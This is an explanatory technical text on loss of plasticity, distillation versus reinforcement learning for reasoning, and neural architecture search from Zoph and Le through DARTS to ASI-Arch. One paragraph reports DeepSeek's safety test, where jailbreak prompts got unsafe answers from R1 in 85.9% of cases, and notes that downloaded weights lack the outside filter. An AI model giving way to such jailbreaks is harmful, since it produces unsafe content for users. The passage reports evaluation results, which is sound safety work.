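The effective rank equals the number of units when all directions are equally strong, and it approaches 1 when a single direction dominates. For the original XOR network on its four rows, the singular values are 2.59 and 0.55, giving an effective rank of 1.59. The alternative weights that compare x1 with x2 give exactly 2. With the first bias at −3, the effective rank is 1. The versions with ranks of 1.59 and 2 both compute XOR, so a fairly low rank is not a fault in itself, but it leaves training with less variety to build on when the task changes.

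The weights tend to grow as well, and large weights can slow learning by making the loss much more sensitive to some parameters than to others. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight, for example, leaves the unit's function unchanged. But the next gradient step then moves the unit's crease only about a quarter as far, while the step in the outgoing weight changes the unit's contribution about four times as much, so no single learning rate suits both.

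#### Evidence from language models

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) reports that dead and duplicate units also accumulated in four kinds of image network, including a transformer, as training accuracy fell over 40 tasks. For language models, the best evidence so far comes from *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* by Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026). They trained transformers of 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary tables, on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each language per turn. After every full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. This test resembles the fresh start but takes less compute, since it compares a network with an earlier version of itself.

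All the models eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly than before. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, and the 83-million model after the seventh. Larger models at first improved, because the other languages helped. The effect was small enough that differences between languages often hid it, but the researchers could fit a formula for its onset:

T = 1.3 × 10^−5 · P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token turns. Doubling the size therefore multiplies the number of turns before onset by only 1.77. For one billion parameters the formula gives 360 turns, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for seven billion it gives about 9 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, with 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, would not reach that point. The 9-trillion figure extrapolates to a network 22 times the size of the largest in the experiment,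 but it fits 2025 results from Springer and colleagues, who found that billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens but found no consistent sign of this at seven billion parameters.

Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when trained on all eight languages mixed from the start, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. No internal measurement reliably predicted the decline. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had almost no activity. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which declined most, the number of such units did not rise after the fifth cycle, even though the model kept getting worse. For now, engineers have to test whether a network can still learn, because they cannot reliably tell by inspecting its units and weights.

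#### Remedies that keep the architecture

Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, resets little-used units. For each hidden unit it keeps a running score u:

u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·(sum of the absolute outgoing weights)

Occasionally, the algorithm resets the lowest-scoring unit in a layer, giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero. Because a new unit's score starts at zero, it is exempt from another reset for a set period. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the algorithm reset about one unit every 200 training steps in a layer of 512 units, which eliminated the gap to the fresh network.

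Another remedy, called shrink and perturb, multiplies all weights by a number slightly below 1 and adds a little random noise. Shrinking keeps the weights small, and the noise can reactivate an inactive unit. The method reduced the gap on CIFAR-100 but did not close it. Shrinking alone, through a penalty on large weights, kept the ImageNet network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Language models may need more than shrinking, since those trained by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues lost plasticity despite a standard setting of weight decay, which also pulls weights toward zero. They list unit resets as a possible remedy but did not test them.

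All these remedies alter weights, so a certificate for the old weights no longer applies. Even resetting an inactive unit can change the network's output. The unit with a bias of −3 is off on all four XOR rows but on at (2, 2), and removing it changes the output there.

### Larger networks and stronger teachers

When a larger network succeeds where everything else has failed, the smaller network's size is the most likely reason for the failures. It is not certain, because larger networks also keep their plasticity longer and may respond better to a given training method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that RL brought no meaningful gains on AIME for two early models with 7 and 16 billion parameters but worked at 32 billion and above. It concludes that RL depends heavily on the capacity of the underlying model. Yet a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model later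 reached 55.5% on AIME 2024 after distillation. The early model may have had a different design, so the comparison is inexact, but 7 billion parameters are evidently enough for a far better score than RL achieved with that model.

DeepSeek's clearest test started two training runs from the same pretrained weights of Qwen2.5-32B. One run used more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning (RL) and reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The other used distillation, training the model to predict, token by token, 800,000 sample responses that DeepSeek had generated with its much larger model R1, and reached 72.6%. The 32-billion-parameter design therefore did not limit the first run to 47.0%. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a version that reached 79.7% with RL after distillation, so 72.6% was not the design's limit either.

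Distillation works well partly because it supplies far more information than this kind of RL. A teacher provides a target for every token, whereas RL gives a single number for a response of several thousand tokens. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two stages. The small model first imitates responses written by the large one. It then writes its own, and training moves its probabilities for each next token toward the teacher's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the second stage brought a Qwen3 model to 74.4% on AIME 2024 in 1,800 GPU-hours, while RL reached 67.6% in 17,920. A newer variant, described in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), raised a model with 1.7 billion parameters from 10% to above 41% in 150 updates. RL brought the same model to about 25% after 150 updates and 35% after 240.

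Successful distillation shows that the design did not cause the earlier failure, but it does not show whether the cause was bad data or bad optimization, because the teacher's outputs are both new data and a denser training signal. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) adds that published comparisons often change the learning rate and the loss function as well as the source of the text.

Failed distillation is even weaker evidence of a design limit. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 6.7% on AIME, or 2 of 30 problems, after training on a small set of worked solutions. A model of the same size trained on DeepSeek's large set scored 40%, or 12 of 30. DeepSeek itself reports only 28.9% for the second model, but the gap is wide with either figure. An engineer who had tried only the small set might have concluded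 that the design could not do better.

### Gains in the weights and gains in the surrounding system

A fixed design can improve a great deal after pretraining. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and updated its weights using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem from the resulting model, R1-Zero, raised the score to 86.7% without further changes to the weights.

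| Model | Change | What changed | AIME 2024 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | RL | weights | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| R1-Zero | vote over 16 answers | surrounding system | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | vote over 64 answers | surrounding system | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | vote over 64 answers | surrounding system | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | vote over 64 answers | surrounding system | 9.3% | 13.4% |

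With 64 answers per problem, the 7-billion-parameter model matched the 32-billion-parameter model and beat its single-answer score. Voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one. This explains the small gain for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training.

The gain from longer reasoning depends on both training and use. RL changes the weights so that the model writes more before answering, but this helps only if the operator pays for the extra tokens. On 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, and it used more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7%, averaging 711 tokens. The two models differ in many other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of length alone. Still, an operator who capped R1's output at 1,000 tokens would lose much of the benefit of its RL training.

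Tools are separate from a model's weights. R1 could not use a calculator or a search engine when Guo and colleagues described it. A model that can run Python code can use it to solve some mathematics problems, including calculations the model does poorly on its own. A score obtained with tools therefore measures the model and its tools together, and an operator can improve that score without changing the network.

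A safety result for one model may not hold for another with the same architecture. DeepSeek put 1,120 safety questions to R1 and V3, which share an architecture and were trained from the same base model. V3 gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of the questions and R1 to 25.2%. When DeepSeek wrapped the questions in jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, the rates were 36.4% for V3 and 85.9% for R1. A filter outside the network cut these jailbreak rates to 2.3% and 4.3%, but anyone who downloads R1's weights gets the model without the filter.

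### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new or only brings out abilities it already had from pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed the question by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, the model has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

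Models trained with RL did better on single attempts, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. RL had made correct answers more frequent on problems the base model could already solve, but some of the base model's rarer solutions were lost. Distilled models solved problems that the base model could not.

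Lucky guesses could inflate such results, since an AIME answer is a number, so the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had answered. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution was sound. A deeper problem is that a language model gives every token some probability above zero, so it would produce any answer given enough attempts. Whether the base model "has" an ability therefore depends on how many attempts one allows.

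Most of these experiments used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and its arithmetic explains why plain RL so rarely goes further. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, each with reward r of 1 or 0, and the update weights each attempt by

(r − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

If one of 16 attempts succeeds, it gets a weight of about 3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. If none succeeds, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 attempts give any signal. Performance then plateaus because feedback is missing, though the plateau looks like a limit of the design.

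Supplying that feedback can break the plateau. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a family of programming puzzles in a new language, on which a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters failed in all 128 attempts. Plain RL made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly. The trained model eventually solved all the test puzzles, so the architecture had not been what prevented it from solving them earlier. The puzzles were artificial and narrow in scope, however, and on other tasks the trained models still did badly when a problem needed a qualitatively different strategy.

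A few examples from a teacher can serve the same purpose. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) picked 20 problems at the edge of each model's ability, trained the model briefly on a teacher's solutions to them, and then applied RL, repeating the cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher contributed outside knowledge, the result is better evidence of the design's room for improvement than of what RL can do alone.

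Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer the best reconciliation, because they controlled all of their models' training data. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL on problems in that range did not raise pass@128 on them. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised it by up to 42 percentage points, and the gain extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations. Some earlier exposure was still necessary, since RL could carry the skill over to a new kind of story when such stories made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1% or less. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar view as the current consensus.

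RL may need to change little to improve a model's reasoning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), RL raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. In a hybrid test, the base model wrote the answers, and the RL model's preferred token was substituted only where the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This hybrid scored 18.4%. Using the base model's own first choice at those positions, after the same opening word, gave only 14.7%, so the RL model's choices contributed to the gain. But forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%, about a third of the whole gain, without changing its weights. An assessor who tests a base model for a hazardous ability with a plain prompt and one attempt per question can therefore underestimate what a user could get from the same weights.

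## Searching for a design automatically

When tests suggest that the design is the obstacle, the engineer can use a program to search for a different one. This is called neural architecture search, and it needs a search space, a strategy and a scoring method, none of which ordinary training supplies. The search space is the set of designs the program may propose. The strategy determines which design to try next. The scoring method estimates how good each design is, usually from its accuracy on validation examples, which were not used to train its weights. Errors on the training examples would be a poor guide because a larger network contains the smaller ones and could always fit those examples at least as well.

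### Counting the candidates

A simple search space can be built around the small XOR network. The two inputs and the output stay fixed, but each hidden layer may have two, three or four units and may use ReLU or one other non-linear function. That gives six options per layer. With up to three hidden layers, the space contains 258 designs: 6 with one hidden layer, 36 with two and 216 with three. With up to ten, it contains about 73 million.

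Image networks have more kinds of parts. A convolution slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Pooling replaces neighboring values with their maximum or average, and a skip connection passes values on unchanged. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) explains that most gradient-based methods search only for a small block, or cell, to keep the number of combinations manageable. They then stack copies of the cell in a pattern that people chose in advance.

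*NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) describes a cell with four points in a row and a connection from every earlier point to every later one. Each of the six connections carries one of five operations (nothing, a skip connection, a small convolution, a larger one, or average pooling), so there are 5^6 = 15,625 possible designs. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) allows a richer cell with four intermediate points, each of which takes two inputs from earlier points and applies one of seven operations to each input. The points have 1, 3, 6 and 10 possible pairs of inputs, so there are 1·3·6·10·(7²)^4, or about 10^9, possible cells. The network uses two different cells, which brings the total to about 10^18 designs.

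Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, put the time to train one such candidate at four GPU-hours on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes that most of this research used. At that rate, training all 15,625 designs of the small space would take one GPU about seven years. Training the 10^18 designs would take a million GPUs more than 400 million years, so a search has to skip nearly all of them.

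### A controller trained by reinforcement learning

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to design another one choice at a time. For each layer, the controller picked a filter height and a filter width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. That gives 64 options per layer, not counting the skip connections it could also add.

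Each round had the same steps. The controller drew a design at random from its current probabilities. The program built that network, trained it for 50 passes through 45,000 images and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. The controller's weights then moved in proportion to

(R − b) × (slope of log P)

where P is the probability the controller had given to the design, R is the reward and b is a running average of earlier scores. The reward was the cube of the accuracy, which widens small gaps: accuracies of 90% and 92% become 0.73 and 0.78. If b stands at 0.75, the controller becomes less likely to repeat the first design's choices and more likely to repeat the second's. The method needs only a score for each design, so it does not matter that a whole layer has no slope.

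Scoring each design required a full training run. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. Later surveys differ on how long this took. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks and *AutoML* (2019) gives 28 days, which would mean 11,200 or 22,400 GPU-days.

The best network the controller found had 39 layers and an error of 4.47% on CIFAR-10. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which increased the parameters from 7.1 million to 37.4 million and lowered the error to 3.65%. Two versions of the human-designed DenseNet had errors of 3.74% and 3.46%. With the manual change, the search roughly matched the best human designs.

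### Mutation and selection

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, replaced the controller with a much simpler procedure:

1. Train 100 networks with random designs. These form the population.
2. Draw 25 of them at random and take the most accurate as the parent.
3. Copy the parent's design and change one thing, either an operation or the source of one connection.
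4. Train the new network for 25 passes, score it and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest network, however good it is, and return to step 2.

The best network in the population has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.99^25) of being in any one draw, so it will have about 22 children during its life of 100 rounds. Removing the oldest network prevents one early success from dominating the search, because a design can persist only through descendants that score well themselves.

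Real and colleagues ran five experiments each with evolution, reinforcement learning and random search, using the same code to train every network. Each experiment trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days. Evolution was ahead early on. By the end, it matched reinforcement learning in accuracy with networks that needed less computation, and both beat random search.

### One set of weights for all candidates

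Both methods throw away the weights of nearly every network they train. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) avoided this waste in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* by building one large network, later known as a supernet, that contains every candidate as a part. Each operation at each position has its own weights, and all candidates that include the operation in that position use them.

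Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the controller proposes designs, and gradient descent updates the shared weights those designs use. In the second, the shared weights stay fixed while the controller learns from validation scores, which now take a moment to compute instead of hours. After training, the program samples several designs, scores each on one small batch of images and trains the best one from scratch. The search took less than 16 hours on a single GPU, and the resulting network had an error of 2.89%.

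The shortcut assumes that a design which does well with borrowed weights would also do well with its own. The XOR network shows how this can fail. Suppose a supernet has three hidden units, and the two-unit candidate uses the first two. Training might settle on

y = h1 − h2 − h3

where h3 has the same incoming weights and bias as h2. The three-unit design then computes XOR exactly. The two-unit candidate, with y = h1 − h2, outputs 1 for the input (1, 1) where it should output 0. The search would rank it lower, although the same design computes XOR perfectly once its last weight moves to −2.

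### DARTS: choosing operations by gradient descent

Liu and colleagues dispensed with the controller as well. In their method, DARTS, every connection computes all its candidate operations at once and mixes the results:

mix(x) = Σ p_k · o_k(x), with p_k = exp(α_k) / Σ exp(α_j)

Here o_k is the k-th operation and α_k is its adjustable score. The softmax formula for p_k turns these scores into positive shares that sum to 1, with higher scores giving larger shares. The shares change smoothly with α, so the loss has a slope with respect to α and gradient descent can adjust the design.

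The search then has two nested problems:

choose α to minimize L_val(w*(α), α)

where w*(α) is the w that minimizes L_train(w, α)

L_val and L_train are the losses on validation and training examples, and w are the network's ordinary weights. Solving the inner problem exactly would require a full training run for every small change in α. DARTS replaces w*(α) with the result of a single training step, w − ξ · (slope of L_train), where ξ is the length of the step. It updates α once, updates w once, and repeats.

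A single connection is enough to follow the arithmetic. Let it have three candidates: a skip connection, which returns x; a weighted connection, which returns w·x and stands in for a convolution; and no connection, which returns 0. Suppose the correct output is 2x, the only example is x = 1 for both losses, and w is already 2. All three α start at 0. The mixture outputs (1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1, and its squared error is 1. In the simplest version, with ξ = 0, one step on α at a learning rate of 0.3 gives:

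| | Skip | Weighted | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Slope of the validation loss with respect to α | 0 | −0.667 | 0.667 |
| α after the step | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| New share | 0.329 | 0.402 | 0.269 |

The mixture's output rises to 1.13 and the loss falls to 0.75. The next step updates w. Because the output is still too low, w increases from 2 to 2.07 at a learning rate of 0.1. The weighted connection on its own would need a w of exactly 2, so the increase compensates for the other two operations.

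Suppose the search ends with α at 1, 1.5 and −0.5. The shares are then 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08, and w has to be 2.88 for the mixture to output 2. DARTS then keeps the operation with the largest share, here the weighted connection, and deletes the rest. (In the full method, each point keeps its two strongest inputs, and "none" cannot be chosen.) With w still at 2.88, the remaining connection outputs 2.88 instead of 2, so Liu and colleagues discard all the weights from the search and train the chosen design from scratch.

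On CIFAR-10 they ran four searches on stacks of 8 cells, picked the best resulting cell, and trained a stack of 20. The four searches took four GPU-days in total, and the final error averaged 2.76%, compared with 3.00% when ξ = 0. The search needed separate validation data. When α and w were trained on the same examples, the error was 3.56% in one variant and 4.16% in another, both worse than the 3.29% from a small random search.

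### Unreliable rankings and collapsed designs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search*, measured how well shared weights rank candidates. They used a space of only 64 designs, so they could train each one separately ten times and establish the true order. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

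Rankings from shared weights had an average tau of about 0.5 with the true order, so they put roughly three in four pairs of designs in the right order. Training each design separately, once, gave a tau of 0.8. The design that came first under shared weights ranked about 16th to 19th on average in the true order. Rankings also shifted during a single run. In one case, tau moved between 0.1 and 0.7 over the last ten passes through the data.

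Shared weights did separate bad designs from good ones, so an engineer can still use them to discard the worst candidates. When Zhang and colleagues gave each candidate its own copy of the shared weights and fine-tuned it, tau rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 within five to ten small batches. *SGAS* (2019) also reports that, for DARTS, rankings during the search are a poor guide to final accuracy.

DARTS can also fail in its own way. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran it on several reduced versions of its original search space, which should have been easier. It filled the cells with skip connections, which have no weights to train. In another space, they included an operation that replaces its input with random noise, and DARTS chose it for five of eight operations.

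The search's validation loss keeps falling even as the designs get worse. Zela and colleagues saw this most clearly in a space of 81 designs, all evaluated beforehand. DARTS came close to the best design, then moved away from it after about 40 passes. Detecting the decline requires retraining the current design from scratch or measuring how sharply the validation loss curves as α changes. Where the curve is sharp, replacing a mixture of operations with a single one can raise the loss a lot. Zela and colleagues therefore stopped the search when this curvature had risen by more than a third in five passes, and went back to the earlier design. Stopping early cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 4.66% to 3.05% in one of the reduced spaces.

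### How much better than random choice?

Li and Talwalkar tested whether the search strategy contributes much. Without a controller or α, they trained a supernet on randomly drawn designs, used the shared weights to score thousands more random designs, and trained the best from scratch.

| Strategy on CIFAR-10 | GPU-days of search | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (Zoph and Le) | 11,200 or 22,400 | 3.65% |
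| Evolution (Real and colleagues) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| Controller with shared weights (Pham and colleagues) | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS (Liu and colleagues) | 4 | 2.76% |
| Random designs with shared weights (Li and Talwalkar) | 2.7 | 2.85% |

Over six complete runs, the random method's average error was 2.92%, so DARTS remained slightly better. On a language task, the random method did slightly better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 55.5 compared with 55.7 for DARTS. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers on new search methods and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Those that released code all left out the random seeds.

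The rows of the table differ in search space and training recipe as well as in strategy. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) removed those differences by comparing the designs found by each of eight methods with the average of designs drawn at random from the same space and trained in the same way. This baseline is weaker than random search, which keeps the best of its draws. Across five image datasets, the methods' designs did worse than the random average in 13 of 40 comparisons.

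The DARTS space explains much of this. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from it, and their accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03%. The published DARTS result corresponds to 97.24%, only 0.21 points above that mean, while differences in the training recipe moved accuracy by more than three points. When 32 designs were retrained with a new random seed, the old and new rankings had a tau of only 0.48. When designs are this close in accuracy, a search cannot gain much, and one training run per design is not enough to rank them reliably.

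Those experiments used small images and a search space that experts had already narrowed to good designs. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, searched larger spaces of networks for phones, using ImageNet photographs and limiting the time a network could take per image. They discarded random designs that did not meet the time limit, so that random search and weight sharing faced the same constraint.

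| Designs in the space | One random design, on average | Best of 50 random designs | Search with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10^21 | 74.1% | 75.4% | 76.3% |
| about 10^28 | 72.1% | 74.6% | 76.4% |
| about 10^43 | 71.7% | 74.6% | 76.6% |

One search took about as much compute as training 15 to 30 random designs. In the largest space, even the best of 250 random designs reached only 74.9%. The criticism of search therefore holds for narrow spaces but not in general. The more good choices people build into the space, the less remains for the algorithm to find. In the largest space, the search beat the random designs by a wide margin, but it barely beat MobileNetV3, a well-known earlier design that scored 76.5% in the same comparison.

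### Tables of trained networks

To compare search strategies fairly, researchers have to hold the space and the training recipe constant, and few have the compute to train thousands of networks for every comparison. Tabular benchmarks avoid this repeated training by publishing results for every design in a small space, all trained with one recipe. A search program can then look up a candidate's accuracy, so anyone can run it hundreds of times with different seeds, give random search the same number of lookups, and measure how far each result falls short of the best design in the space.

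The first large table, NAS-Bench-101, covers about 423,000 designs. Each cell has at most seven points, nine connections and three operations, according to *Neural Architecture Performance Prediction Using Graph Neural Networks* (2020). The table's makers trained every design three times at each of four training lengths, producing more than five million trained networks according to *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025). But the cap on connections does not suit supernets, and *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (2020) notes that weight-sharing methods can use only parts of the space. Dong and Yang's table of 15,625 designs has no such cap. It covers three image datasets with fixed divisions into training, validation and test images, and records accuracy after every training pass.

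A shared table of results makes failures easy to see. *CoLLM-NAS* (Li, Lin and Wang, 2025) lists the original DARTS at 54.30% accuracy on Dong and Yang's CIFAR-10 test and a repaired version, DARTS-, at 93.80%. The original's score was the same in every run, so an unlucky random seed does not explain it.

Training every design is feasible only in a small search space, and the tables mostly contain small image networks. A strategy that performs best on them may not perform best among 10^43 designs, where a program cannot look up each design's results.

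### Networks for phones and embedded chips

Search has an obvious use on phones and embedded chips, where a network must meet limits on time, memory or energy and the best design may differ from one device to the next. The score can include such limits. One common reward, which Bender and colleagues describe, is

accuracy × (T/T0)^β

where T is the network's running time, T0 is the target and β is a negative number. With β = −0.1, a network that is 20% too slow loses about 1.8% of its reward. Bender and colleagues typically needed seven searches with different values of β to hit a given target, and they devised another reward to avoid the repetition. An engineer can add other qualities to the score in the same way, including provable robustness.

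The methods that Li and colleagues compare in 2025 mostly work in two stages. Engineers first train a supernet, then search it for the most accurate part that stays within a limit on computation. They can reuse the same supernet for different limits. Searches of one supernet, OFA (Once-for-All), found networks that reach 75.5% accuracy on ImageNet with 200 million arithmetic operations per image and 78.2% with 399 million. MobileNetV2, a hand-tuned network, reaches 72.0% with 300 million, and the cell that DARTS found in 2018 reaches 73.3% with 574 million. Li and colleagues propose having language models run the second stage, which added at most 0.4 percentage points to OFA's results.

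These budgets count operations, but two networks with equal counts can run at different speeds on a phone, because chips handle some operations better than others and also spend time moving data. HW-NAS-Bench, which builds on Dong and Yang's table, therefore records speed and energy use on six devices. For a particular product, the engineer still has to measure the best candidates on the product's own chip.

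Large language models are a harder case, because training a full-size candidate even twice costs too much. SK Telecom's small trial runs for A.X K2 amount to a search in which people choose the designs to try and test very few of them.

### The limit moves to the search space

Search normally ends before final training begins. In the methods of Real, Pham, Liu, and Zoph and Le, the search produces a design, and ordinary training then sets the weights without changing the layers or connections. The deployed network is as fixed as one a person designed. In some two-stage methods, the chosen network keeps its weights from the supernet, but its design is still fixed.

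Safety evidence about a deployed network's behavior has to come from its final weights. If developers train the winning design from scratch, any test or certificate made with the search's weights applies to a different network. Even weights kept from the search behave differently once the program removes the rest of a DARTS mixture, as the jump from 2 to 2.88 showed.

The search as a whole also has a hypothesis class, which contains every function that at least one design in the space can compute. This class is larger than any single design's, but people still set its boundary. Zoph and Le's controller could use a sine function only after they had added it to the list of options. Real and colleagues chose the number of cells and filters by hand. In the DARTS space, Yang and colleagues found that the number of cells affected accuracy much more than the operations inside them. When they replaced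 the DARTS operations with a deliberately inferior set, average accuracy changed by only 0.18 points.

A proof about limits can cover every design in a search space, just as it can cover every setting of a network's weights. If all the candidates have one hidden ReLU unit and differ only in their training settings, none of them can compute XOR. If all are transformers with at most 61 layers and the usual precision, each stays within TC0 in a single pass. These limits hold whichever candidate the search selects and however it is later retrained, but the proofs no longer apply once someone adds a new kind of operation to the search space.

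## Search by language models, and redesign of networks already trained

A language model can extend a search space on its own, because it writes each candidate design as program code instead of choosing from a list. The search is limited by the automatic checks that the code must pass and by the kinds of design the model tends to write. Engineers have also begun to redesign trained networks by replacing some of their parts, then training them further for a comparatively short time to recover lost performance.

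### One cycle of ASI-Arch

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system in which language models propose designs, write the code and interpret the results. The system searches for better forms of linear attention, which, like the recurrent layers in *Olmo Hybrid*, relies on a memory of fixed size. The computation linear attention needs grows in proportion to the text's length, whereas ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the length.

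The baseline was DeltaNet, a linear-attention design whose memory links keys to values. Suppose the memory currently returns m for some key, and a new value v arrives for that key. The layer changes the stored value to

m + β·(v − m)

where β is a number computed from the text. With m = 3, v = 5 and β = 0.5, the memory afterwards returns 4.

A cycle of the search runs as follows:

1. **Propose and implement.** The program draws a parent from the ten best designs so far and four further examples from those ranked 11th to 50th. It adds three notes from a library of about 150, which summarize some 100 research papers. A language model then writes the reasoning for a new design and its code in one go.
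2. **Check.** Another language model compares the reasoning with the five most similar earlier proposals and rejects near-copies. Further checks look for coding errors, such as a layer that can see future tokens.
3. **Train small.** The program trains a version with 20 million parameters on one billion tokens. If the code crashes, a debugging agent gets the error log and revises it. The system discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because so large a gain probably means that the answers have leaked.
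4. **Score.** The score is the average of three numbers: the improvement in loss, the improvement in benchmark accuracy (both squeezed so that extreme values count for less) and a language model's rating of the design.
5. **Analyse.** A language model compares the result with those of the parent and other close relatives, and records what each change seems to have done.
6. **Promote.** High scorers join the pool of 50 from which later cycles draw. Designs that beat DeltaNet become candidates for a larger test.

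The system ran 1,773 of these experiments, and 1,350 designs beat DeltaNet and passed the filters. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of these designs at 340 million parameters, and 105 of those counted as state of the art in the paper's own comparison. They then trained five finalists at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours (about 830 GPU-days), less than a tenth of what Zoph and Le's search needed, although the chips differ.

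| Model at 1.3 billion parameters | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best ASI-Arch finalist | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Weakest ASI-Arch finalist | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

The best finalist beats DeltaNet by 0.97 points, while Mamba2, a strong human design, beats DeltaNet by 0.34. This finalist sends information along several parallel paths, some short-range and some long-range. Its main novelty is that each path has its own gate, so the paths' weights no longer have to sum to 1.

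The margin is less impressive on closer inspection. On the eight tests that had guided the search the best design gained 1.52 points, but on the six new ones it gained only 0.25. The weakest finalist did worse overall than Mamba2. A single test can also move the average by about half a point. Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, comes out 0.58 points below the original, and 0.47 of that comes from one set of yes/no questions. (The language model that rated designs had worked from a scale on which DeltaNet was worth 5 and Gated DeltaNet 10.)

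The finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so the comparison did not account for the extra training time.

### Other ways to divide the work

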